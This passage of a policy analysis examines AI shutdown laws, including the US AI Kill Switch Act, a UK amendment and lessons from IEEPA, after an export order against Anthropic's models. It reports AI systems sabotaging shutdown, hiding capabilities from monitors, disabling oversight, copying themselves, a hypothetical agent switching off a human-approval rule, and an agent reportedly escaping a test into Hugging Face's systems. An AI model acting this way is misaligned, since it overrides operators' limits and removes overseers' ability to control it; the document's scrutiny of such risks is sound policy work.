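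Still, the government had some reason to worry. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Fable, which it had released to the public, differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Officials who learned of a small flaw in those safeguards could reasonably fear a larger one. Krikorian, who strongly criticised the order, was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings. The general danger was probably real, but the public evidence that this jailbreak made it imminent is weak.

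### An earlier quarrel with the government

Many observers suspected a different motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military contracts. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow use of their models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

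The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so the military had to stop using its models and defence contractors couldn't use them for government work. Kahn dates this to early March, while Just Security puts it in February. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Rozenshtein calls it legally dubious.

After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks had previously accused the company of being "woke" and of using fear to win favourable regulation. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

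Kahn also quotes people who doubted that this was a punishment. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security.

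Two weeks later the government also asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a binding order three days after launch. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused a request, that would explain much of the difference. His account is hard to reconcile with the company's, and no public document shows which is right.

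### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown notes that the letter offered no such exemption for Fable 5, the model the public used.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it was switched off.

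Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. These promises go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, and the company made them just as the government was deciding whether to let it sell its main product again. However, some of them continued existing work, and the company had its own interest in closer ties. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

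### A stretched power or a missing law

The episode can be read as the government stretching an old power to a new purpose, and the legal evidence for this reading is strong. Officials had mostly used these letters to stop chips from reaching particular customers in China, but they used this one to control remote access to a model by nearly everyone who was not American. The stated reason, national security, was the usual one for export controls. The order therefore widened what the power covered, while most exam shutdowns used the same kind of cut for a new reason.

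The other reading, which also has some support, is that officials faced a real danger and had no proper law for it. The executive order was voluntary, and the administration had dropped an earlier rule that would have put some model weights on the control list. Sanctions law would have fitted no better, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, partly because it protects the free flow of information. Even Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

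A gap in the law helps explain why Commerce turned to export controls, but not why the order was so broad or gave so few reasons. A letter limited to users in the listed countries would have matched the cited rule much better, and blocking by location is generally easier than checking nationality. Officials could also have described the danger to Anthropic in writing. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could use a temporary category on its control list to publish a threshold for all developers. That would take longer, so it might not have worked on the first evening, but it was a possible next step during the 18 days the controls lasted.

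The evidence doesn't establish that national security was a pretext for punishing Anthropic. A company with a stake in Anthropic's success did report a jailbreak, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had dealt with it. Hegseth's remark shows that one senior official was pleased, but he ran a different department. On the other hand, a government that wanted to punish a company could have done so effectively in less than three weeks. Internal messages between officials might settle the question, but the lawsuit produced none that are public.

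The military-intelligence rule is more likely to have been a pretext. Nothing public suggests that Commerce had found a foreign spy agency using Fable, and its concern seems to have been the jailbreak. Officials probably cited the rule because it allowed them to act the same evening. As with West Bengal's exam shutdown, officials can misstate the ground for an order while sincerely believing it is needed.

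Commerce also doesn't appear to have dropped its claim that remote use of a model can be an export. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that offers AI products over the cloud, especially security tools. The department now has a letter it can copy and knows a large developer will comply within hours. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein argued that Congress would have to create a proper framework if the government wanted to switch models on and off. Members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

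## What the proposed AI shutdown laws would allow, clause by clause

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic partly because no law let the government switch off an AI model directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it that power. The bill would require companies that run the largest AI systems to keep a working off switch, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after certain kinds of incident.

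Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will then be in a stronger position because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. President Trump could still veto the bill. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

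In September the Senate blocked a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have made developers install a shutdown mechanism (Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Its sponsor, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had asked for unanimous consent to advance it. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) described a quarrel between two Republicans over the idea. That week Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). If Warner is right, Congress may pass a shutdown law in the days after a disaster, when few members will have time to study its definitions.

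### Which companies and systems fall under the bill

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the system to others through an online service, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. That includes the largest developers and perhaps a cloud company that resells another firm's model. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

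Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025 and could not have met the revenue test by itself. The test probably means that a company qualifies through any one of its large systems and then has duties for all of them. A start-up with a single new model would still be exempt, however dangerous the model was.

The dollar figures can change. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary must update the definitions of both the companies and the systems through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance national security capabilities, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. The bill sets no minimum, so a later Secretary could lower the $100 million threshold to $10 million without asking Congress.

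Some updating of the $100 million figure makes sense because, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed figure would gradually exempt systems as large as today's. Changing a rule also normally requires public notice and comment, which the June letter did not go through.

The bill lets the Secretary redefine companies and systems, but only Congress could change the definition of a covered incident. This is one of the bill's better protections, though the definition is already loose. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill doesn't give it that power.

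### The four kinds of covered incident

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither can veto it. The Secretary must also determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a fear that one might happen is not enough. India's law uses similar wording, but its Home Ministry still cited the need to avert an emergency, so the past tense doesn't guarantee much. The American test is tighter because it specifies particular kinds of event.

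| Covered incident | Minimum harm |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | None |

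None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

The second kind is closest to the catastrophes that supporters describe. Economic damage is easier to exaggerate than ten deaths, because estimates of it can differ as widely as those for Iraq's exam shutdowns. An official who wanted to reach $100 million could choose the highest estimate.

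The definition of the first kind does not specify who does the interfering. Read literally, it covers an angry engineer or an outside hacker as well as an AI system that resists being turned off. The third kind requires someone to establish what a system intended, which is difficult even with people.

The fourth kind is the broadest. In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

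- disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context"
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining access to its own weights without permission

The bill introduces these examples with "including", so other cases can count. It doesn't define a "high-stakes context", though a hospital or a bank would presumably qualify. Journalists routinely call university entrance exams "high-stakes", so an AI tutor that ignored its operator's instructions during exam week might also count.

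### An incident that harms nobody

Suppose a phone company uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints. The agent runs on a large model from a developer covered by the bill. The company wants the complaints resolved, but the agent starts closing them to shorten the queue. It also turns off a rule that a person must approve each closure. An hour later a supervisor notices, restores the rule and reopens the complaints, and no customer loses anything.

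This is a covered incident because the agent was in ordinary use, pursued a goal that nobody intended, and altered a safety restriction without permission. The developer would have to report it to the Secretary within 15 days of learning about it. The bill excuses a company's trivial violations of the law if the company corrects them within 30 days, but it doesn't exempt trivial incidents.

The Secretary could now order the developer to act. The action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a sensible Secretary would order a small fix or nothing. Shutting the model down worldwide would be clearly disproportionate, and a court would probably agree, but the order would take effect before a court had reviewed it. Proportionality is almost the only limit on the power in a case like this, and the first person to decide whether an order is proportionate is the official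 who wants to issue it.

The problem grows if such incidents are common, as they may well be once millions of people use agents. Every large developer would then have reported a few, so the requirement that an incident has occurred would nearly always be met, and the Secretary could choose when to act. The condition for an exam shutdown in Iraq is just as easy to meet.

The past tense is also a problem here because the bill sets no date after which an incident that has occurred stops justifying an order. An old incident could therefore justify an order even after any emergency has ended.

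### What an order can require

The bill requires every company it covers to be able to stop a system from producing answers, end users' access to it, suspend particular users, and shut it down. An order may include any of these measures. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could also order something milder, such as slowing the system down.

The power to suspend particular users goes furthest beyond dealing with rogue AI. A company must be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Most AI companies can already ban users, but this clause would let a federal official identify users for suspension, even for reasons unrelated to an AI system misbehaving. A use pattern might be asking a chatbot for help organising a march that has no permit.

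A binding order to suspend those users would still require a covered incident and would have to be proportionate to it. But companies might act on an informal request once they have the capability, as Chinese chatbot companies seem to have done during the entrance exam.

The requirement for an incident is also weaker in the bill's rulemaking section, where the Secretary must consider graduated measures, from slowing a system to shutting it down, that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. Such rules might make companies restrict a system before an incident has happened. The bill is unclear on whether the Secretary could require that or could only require companies to have the tools ready.

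Shutdown orders under the proposed laws do not expire. Even India, whose officials can renew a shutdown repeatedly, limits each order to 15 days. Under the American bill, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

### How a company could fight an order

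A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and if no reply comes, the request counts as refused. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week without getting a reply.

The bill also expressly lets it go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, which is a real protection. It wouldn't have to wait for the Secretary's reply first, and the judges could presumably suspend the order while they considered the case.

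But the bill gives this route only to the company. In June, a customer sued and Anthropic did not. A company that wants its main product back within days has more to gain from bargaining than from suing. Its customers might find other legal grounds to sue.

Most companies would obey an order before contesting it, because defying one would be very expensive. After giving notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and up to $2 million a day for breaking other parts of the law. A company that only just met the $500 million revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that.

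The public might learn very little about why a system was shut down. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order but has no deadline and no duty to publish anything. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. There is a good reason for the exemption, since attackers could use a detailed incident report to repeat the incident, but the government would often base its decision on those same reports. Users might know that their service had stopped but be unable to find out whether the cause was a near disaster or a complaints agent that had gone beyond its instructions.

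### Whether it covers the events its sponsors cite

Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the problems behind two recent events. One was the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The other was in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

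The June case is a poor match for the bill's covered incidents. Researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had interfered with a shutdown, no model was known to have hidden anything, and there were no reports of deaths or large losses. The remaining category is loss of control. An official could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, in a high-stakes field such as cybersecurity. But the model was doing what its user asked, and the researchers' work probably counted as testing. Lieu's office said the bill also deals with models that have "insufficient guardrails", but weak guardrails are not a covered incident.

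If a Secretary did accept the argument about jailbreaks, any successful jailbreak outside testing could become grounds for an order. That would turn a power over AI systems that disobey people into a different power, over systems that follow instructions from the wrong people. This second power may also be worth having.

The July case is less clear, because a court could decide either way on whether the bill's exclusion for testing covers it. The exclusion would seem to apply because, as Broadband Breakfast notes, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live systems weren't one, so there is a decent argument that the exclusion stopped applying once the agent got out of the test environment. OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was still "other structured testing", a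 term the bill doesn't define.

The timing helps explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the testing exclusion was evidently in the draft before the sponsors could consider that case.

This creates pressure to widen the law before it exists. If Congress passes the bill unchanged and another agent escapes from a test, the Secretary would have to tell an alarmed public that the new kill switch may not apply, or stretch the meaning of "loss-of-control scenario", which would be much easier. Congress could remove the exclusion instead, but companies might then test less, or record less of what they found, for fear of triggering an order. Lieu is separately drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which seems a better place to deal with escapes.

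Some supporters already describe the power more broadly than the bill does. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, said it would let the government shut AI systems down "when they threaten national security". Neither mentioned the bill's requirement that an incident must already have occurred. People who learn about the law from such statements may see nothing wrong with an order that ignores this requirement.

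### Supporters and critics

In support of requiring an off switch, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the requirement to help business, because customers will trust systems that someone can stop. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this isn't evidence that they want a cabinet secretary to decide when to use it.

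The best argument for the government's power to give orders is what happened in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. The bill would define the event that justifies an order, require proportionality and provide a route to court. But it would leave the export power in place, so an official who couldn't show that a covered incident had occurred could still send a company a letter like the one in June.

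The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the off switch a backdoor that attackers will try to use. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for officials, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The comparison is weak for models that run on a company's own servers. Anthropic turned off two such models within hours in June, though no law required a switch, and under the bill the company would still control the switch.

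The same piece argues more persuasively that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. It also warns that foreign governments may avoid American AI if the US government can have it turned off. The June order had already given them reason to worry about this.

Other critics doubt that an order would work when it mattered most. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. An order to the company would then achieve little. DW adds that the law would still depend on private companies cooperating. Giella reports that Bill Gates thinks such a system is still some way off and would prefer compulsory monitoring.

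If these critics are right, a Secretary's shutdown order would work best against ordinary products whose makers obey it, and worst against a system that was out of control, which is the emergency used to justify the power. Exam shutdowns have a similar flaw, because they do little to stop organised cheats.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains more broadly that such proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who may order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. Lieu and Moran's bill is reasonably clear on the first two points. On the third, it is clear about a disaster that kills ten people but vague about almost everything smaller.

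### The British amendment

British MPs have considered a shutdown power with a higher threshold but a wider reach. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or whole data centres (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, led the amendment, and eleven other MPs from several parties backed it. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the amendment with Sobel.

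Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that Britain could not "pull the plug" if a dangerous AI cyberattack took place or AI took over its data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The phone company's complaints agent would clearly not meet this test.

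| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A compromise involving AI poses a catastrophic risk |
| Minimum harm | None for three of the four kinds | None yet, but a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe |
| Systems under test | Excluded | Mostly outside, because the system must be available to many people or to essential services |
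| Largest target | An AI system | A whole data centre |
| Time limit | None | None |
| Report to lawmakers | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with reasons |

The British test still defines the role of AI loosely. A system need only have "contributed to" the compromise, and it need not have acted autonomously. An ordinary cyberattack would meet the second condition if a criminal gang had used a chatbot to write part of it. The test also has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

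Shutting down a data centre is the larger worry because it could cut off customers who have nothing to do with the AI system in question. It would be more like an internet shutdown than like switching off Fable 5. Sobel quotes the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity" (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026, a copy of the Hansard record for 16 June).

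The amendment's enforcement clause could be used without an emergency, so officials could in principle shut down a data centre for failing to hold a required exercise. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, set up secure communications and hold regular exercises, and failing to do so would be a crime. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence, or "may be about to" do so, regulations could let officials close the premises or turn systems off.

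The operator could then ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, against enforcement action but not against an emergency order. The ordinary courts could presumably still review such an order. The amendment does better on openness. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons within a week and try to arrange a debate in each House, whereas the American Secretary could wait months before reporting to Congress.

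In the debate on 16 June, MPs also discussed kill switches as a threat. One said Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of buses imported from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the US order against Fable 5 as a reason not to depend on foreign suppliers. A British power over data centres would do little to reduce this risk, since an American company can switch off its model from the United States.

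The Commons doesn't seem to have added Sobel's amendment to the bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three amendments, including a digital sovereignty proposal that lost by 77 to 255. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that members of the Lords were still tabling amendments in late August.

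### A broader definition in the US Senate

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, covers a much wider range of things that could go wrong. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it in September 2025 with one co-sponsor from each party, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI systems for the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident".

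That term includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market. This breadth is reasonable in a guide for testers, because the government should want to know about slow harms as well as sudden ones. But it would make a poor statutory trigger, because an erosion of the labour market has no clear beginning or end, and economists would argue for years about how much of it any one model had caused.

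S. 2938 defines "incident" broadly, though it doesn't use the term to authorise emergency shutdowns. Drafters often reuse definitions from earlier bills, and if a later shutdown law borrowed this one, a Secretary could order a chatbot offline for causing too many job losses.

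## Which limits could keep an AI shutdown power narrow

Congress tried to write a narrow emergency power in 1977 with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block trade and freeze property during a declared emergency. It replaced a looser law that presidents had stretched for decades. IEEPA's history helps show how well the limits people propose for AI shutdown orders might work.

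### How IEEPA grew

The looser law was the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that Congress extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). Presidents later used it to limit foreign investment and tax imports. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. The House committee behind the new law wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief".

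The president can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad. The president must also give Congress reasons, report to it every six months, and renew each emergency every year or it ends. On paper, IEEPA is stricter about time than the AI Kill Switch Act, under which orders never expire.

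Presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024. In an update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 by September 2025, 46 of them still in force. On average, emergencies declared in the 1980s lasted four years, those from the 1990s lasted 11, and those from the 2000s had already lasted 15. President Jimmy Carter declared the first in 1979, after Iranians took US embassy staff hostage. The hostages came home in 1981, but President Trump renewed the emergency in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

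The reasons presidents gave for these orders widened too. Early orders cited "the situation in Iran" or the actions of Nicaragua's government, while later ones cited human rights abuses, corruption and threats to democracy. Presidents also moved from targeting governments to targeting individuals. A 2001 order about the Balkans left out the word "foreign", so it could reach US citizens. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, describes IEEPA today as "a routine foreign policy tool".

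The count somewhat exaggerates the growth. Under the old law, a president could use one emergency for many purposes, while IEEPA requires a new declaration for each. Congress also often told presidents to use IEEPA, so legislators approved of some of the widening. But neither point explains why so many supposedly brief emergencies last for decades.

Courts did little about this for a long time because they rarely review whether an emergency exists, as the Brennan Center for Justice acknowledged in a Supreme Court brief about tariffs. In 2025 Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under IEEPA, and he based most of them on an emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits. It is hard to see how a persistent deficit is the "unusual" threat that IEEPA requires.

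On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA doesn't authorise any tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, and the majority held that this doesn't include taxing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Court therefore didn't need to decide whether a trade deficit can be an emergency. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs but let them continue during the appeals, and the final ruling came more than a year after the first tariff order.

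### Harm thresholds and closed lists

A numerical threshold, such as ten deaths, leaves less room for interpretation than loose wording. It also requires a minimum level of harm, so an order can't become lawful just because it has become easy to issue. The evidence that a threshold would work is indirect, because none of the shutdown laws in India, Egypt or Iraq had one, but no exam shutdown could have met a threshold of ten deaths.

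A threshold in money is a much weaker limit. If holding India's medical entrance exam again cost families and the state just $50 for each of its 2.2 million candidates, the total would be $110 million, above the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold. An official could also reach the threshold by adding up small losses over a year. A safer threshold would count deaths, injuries and hours without an essential service, all from a single event.

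Officials would still have to show that an AI system caused the harm. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of each other. Giella reports that the Trump administration said the incidents were not linked, while some people saw them as a warning about AI and cyberattacks. In the first hours of such an outage, an official could blame the wrong system in good faith.

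A closed list of incidents also deals with loose wording, by naming the events that count and leaving out "including" and "such as". IEEPA allows a comparison because it contains both a narrow test and a vaguer one. In 1977 Congress withheld the power to permanently confiscate foreign property. It restored that power after the attacks of September 2001, but only for when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack from abroad. Casey and colleagues found apparently only one use of it by January 2024, against Iraqi government property in 2003. Presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the vaguer test since the law was passed.

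Part of this difference must come from the measure, because confiscation is more drastic than a freeze and the government could often use ordinary forfeiture proceedings instead. Still, the difference is the best evidence in IEEPA's history that a specific trigger can keep a power narrow. The tariff ruling also supports using lists. The judges reasoned that Congress had listed the president's powers in such detail that it would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to include them.

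The usual way to get around a closed list is to include a vague item, as the American AI bill does with "loss-of-control scenario". Congress can also add to the list after a shock, as it did with confiscation in 2001, but that at least requires a vote.

### Forbidden purposes and past harm

A law could forbid AI shutdown orders that aim to protect an exam, stop criticism of the government or enforce a company's terms of service. This would prevent officials from widening the list of accepted reasons by adding new ones that each resemble the last. The ban should work well against officials who are open about their aims, like Iraq's education ministry, but poorly against those who hide them. West Bengal's home department, for example, left the exams out of its order.

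Since 1988, IEEPA has similarly barred controls on "informational materials" such as films and publications. A customer that sued over the June order against Anthropic argued that this protected Fable 5 and its answers, according to Harvard Law Review. But the Commerce Department had used export rules, which come from a different statute, so a ban in one law may only lead officials to use another.

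An order's purpose is sometimes easier to infer from its timing than from an official's words. A law could require a judge's prior approval for any shutdown order in the month before a national election, whatever reason the government gives, so that an official couldn't avoid this requirement by rewording the order.

A law that requires harm to have already occurred should rule out orders based on "apprehension" alone. But India's Home Ministry got around similar wording in 2026, and officials can also cite an old or trivial incident. To prevent this, the law could also require that the incident happened within the past week and that the same system is likely to cause more harm.

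Requiring a regulator to wait until harm has occurred has the most serious drawback of the nine limits. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a scenario in which a regulator receives evidence of an imminent emergency and needs several companies to switch off their systems at once. A regulator bound by this limit would act too late to prevent the harm.

### Judges and second signatures

Requiring a court's permission before a shutdown addresses the problem of late review. The Jharkhand order is the most promising example, but its rule suits exams, which officials schedule in advance. An AI system could start damaging a power grid without warning, so a law could let the government act first and make the shutdown order lapse after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it.

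Requiring confirmation within 24 hours is a weak limit if the same government confirms the order, as it did under India's 2017 rules. Confirmation by a judge is better, provided the judge hears from someone other than the government. IEEPA lets officials show classified evidence to a court without the other side present. If an AI law did the same, a judge who had to decide quickly would probably approve most orders. Having a security-cleared lawyer argue for the users could help.

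The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives already provides for court orders in less urgent matters. If the Homeland Security Secretary believes that a company is about to break the law, the attorney general can ask a district judge for an order. Oddly, the Secretary can shut down the company's system without a judge's approval.

Officials could also avoid the court by making an informal request, and a company that depends on government goodwill will often agree. China's chatbot limits perhaps came about this way.

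A related check is to require a second body's consent, so that officials who benefit from a shutdown and suffer little from it can't order one alone. This works only if the second body stands to lose from a shutdown, as Iraq's communications ministry did but Rajasthan's review committee did not.

For AI, the second signature could come from a regulator responsible for hospitals, banks or other heavy users of the system. A president can get around this by appointing a loyal regulator, and a cabinet can overrule the regulator, as Iraq's did. A duty only to consult is weaker still. IEEPA requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance", but its use still grew.

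### Expiry and published reasons

Automatic expiry should stop an order from continuing out of habit, but IEEPA shows that it achieves little when the person who issued the order can also renew it. In June 2012 the White House missed the deadline to renew an emergency over Russian uranium, and President Barack Obama declared a new one four days later. Another emergency, over Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, yet the Brennan Center lists it as still in force. Manipur's repeated renewals show the same weakness.

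Congress could originally end these emergencies with a resolution that the president couldn't veto. The Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress had to switch to a kind that the president can veto. By January 2024, no emergency had ended against a president's wishes. The better rule is for an order to end after two weeks unless the legislature votes to continue it.

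Even that wouldn't stop exam shutdowns, which usually end within hours. A law needs a separate limit on how often officials can issue an order, perhaps one per system per year.

Publishing the reasons for orders lets people see when the accepted grounds widen but doesn't prevent it. Officials find it harder to copy old orders when readers can see that the text hasn't changed, and judges can review the published reasons. But India's officials often ignored their duty to publish, and IEEPA's public declarations grew longer as the accepted grounds widened.

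A law could invalidate a shutdown order, and let the company restore its service, if the government hasn't published specific facts to support the order within 48 hours. Officials could leave out details that would help an attacker. The duty to publish should also cover informal requests, or officials would have good reason to prefer them to formal orders. Officials could still publish a few sentences that repeat the wording of the law, so a judge should be able to reject an order that contains no facts.

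### Making the agency pay

Compensation most directly addresses the best-supported cause of the widening in accepted reasons for shutdowns. Having to pay companies may have helped turn Iraq's communications ministry against exam shutdowns. The award against Senegal was too small and came too late to have such an effect.

The amount of compensation would need to be set carefully. The smallest company covered by the American bill would earn $500 million a year from its system, so an 18-day shutdown, the length of the June controls, would cost it about $25 million in revenue. A company with a hundred times the revenue would lose about $2.5 billion, and an agency that expected to pay that much for a shutdown might hesitate to order one during a real disaster.

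A small share may be enough, since in the earlier model of an official's choice, bearing 2 per cent of the public's cost stopped the exam shutdown but not the riot shutdown. Two per cent of those two losses would be $500,000 and $50 million. The agency would have to pay even when its order was lawful, because the aim is to make officials consider the cost, not to punish them.

Compensation also has to come from the ordering agency's own budget, because if the treasury pays, the official who signs the order loses nothing. A company might give up its claim in return for getting its product back sooner, so the law should forbid such waivers and let customers claim too. I would put compensation and early court review ahead of the other limits, since officials can satisfy most of the others with better paperwork.

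### Three invented cases

The differences are easier to see with examples. Suppose that one country lets its interior minister order an AI shutdown whenever it is "necessary for public safety". A second country has a narrow law with these conditions:

- In the past seven days, an AI system acting outside a test and against its operator's instructions has killed at least ten people, or cut off electricity, water or emergency calls for at least 100,000.
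- The same system is likely to do more damage if it keeps running.
- The order doesn't aim to restrict speech, protect an exam or enforce terms of service.
- An independent safety board consents, and the order lapses after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it.
- The order ends after 14 days unless the legislature votes to extend it.
- The ministry publishes the facts within 48 hours and pays 2 per cent of the losses from its own budget.

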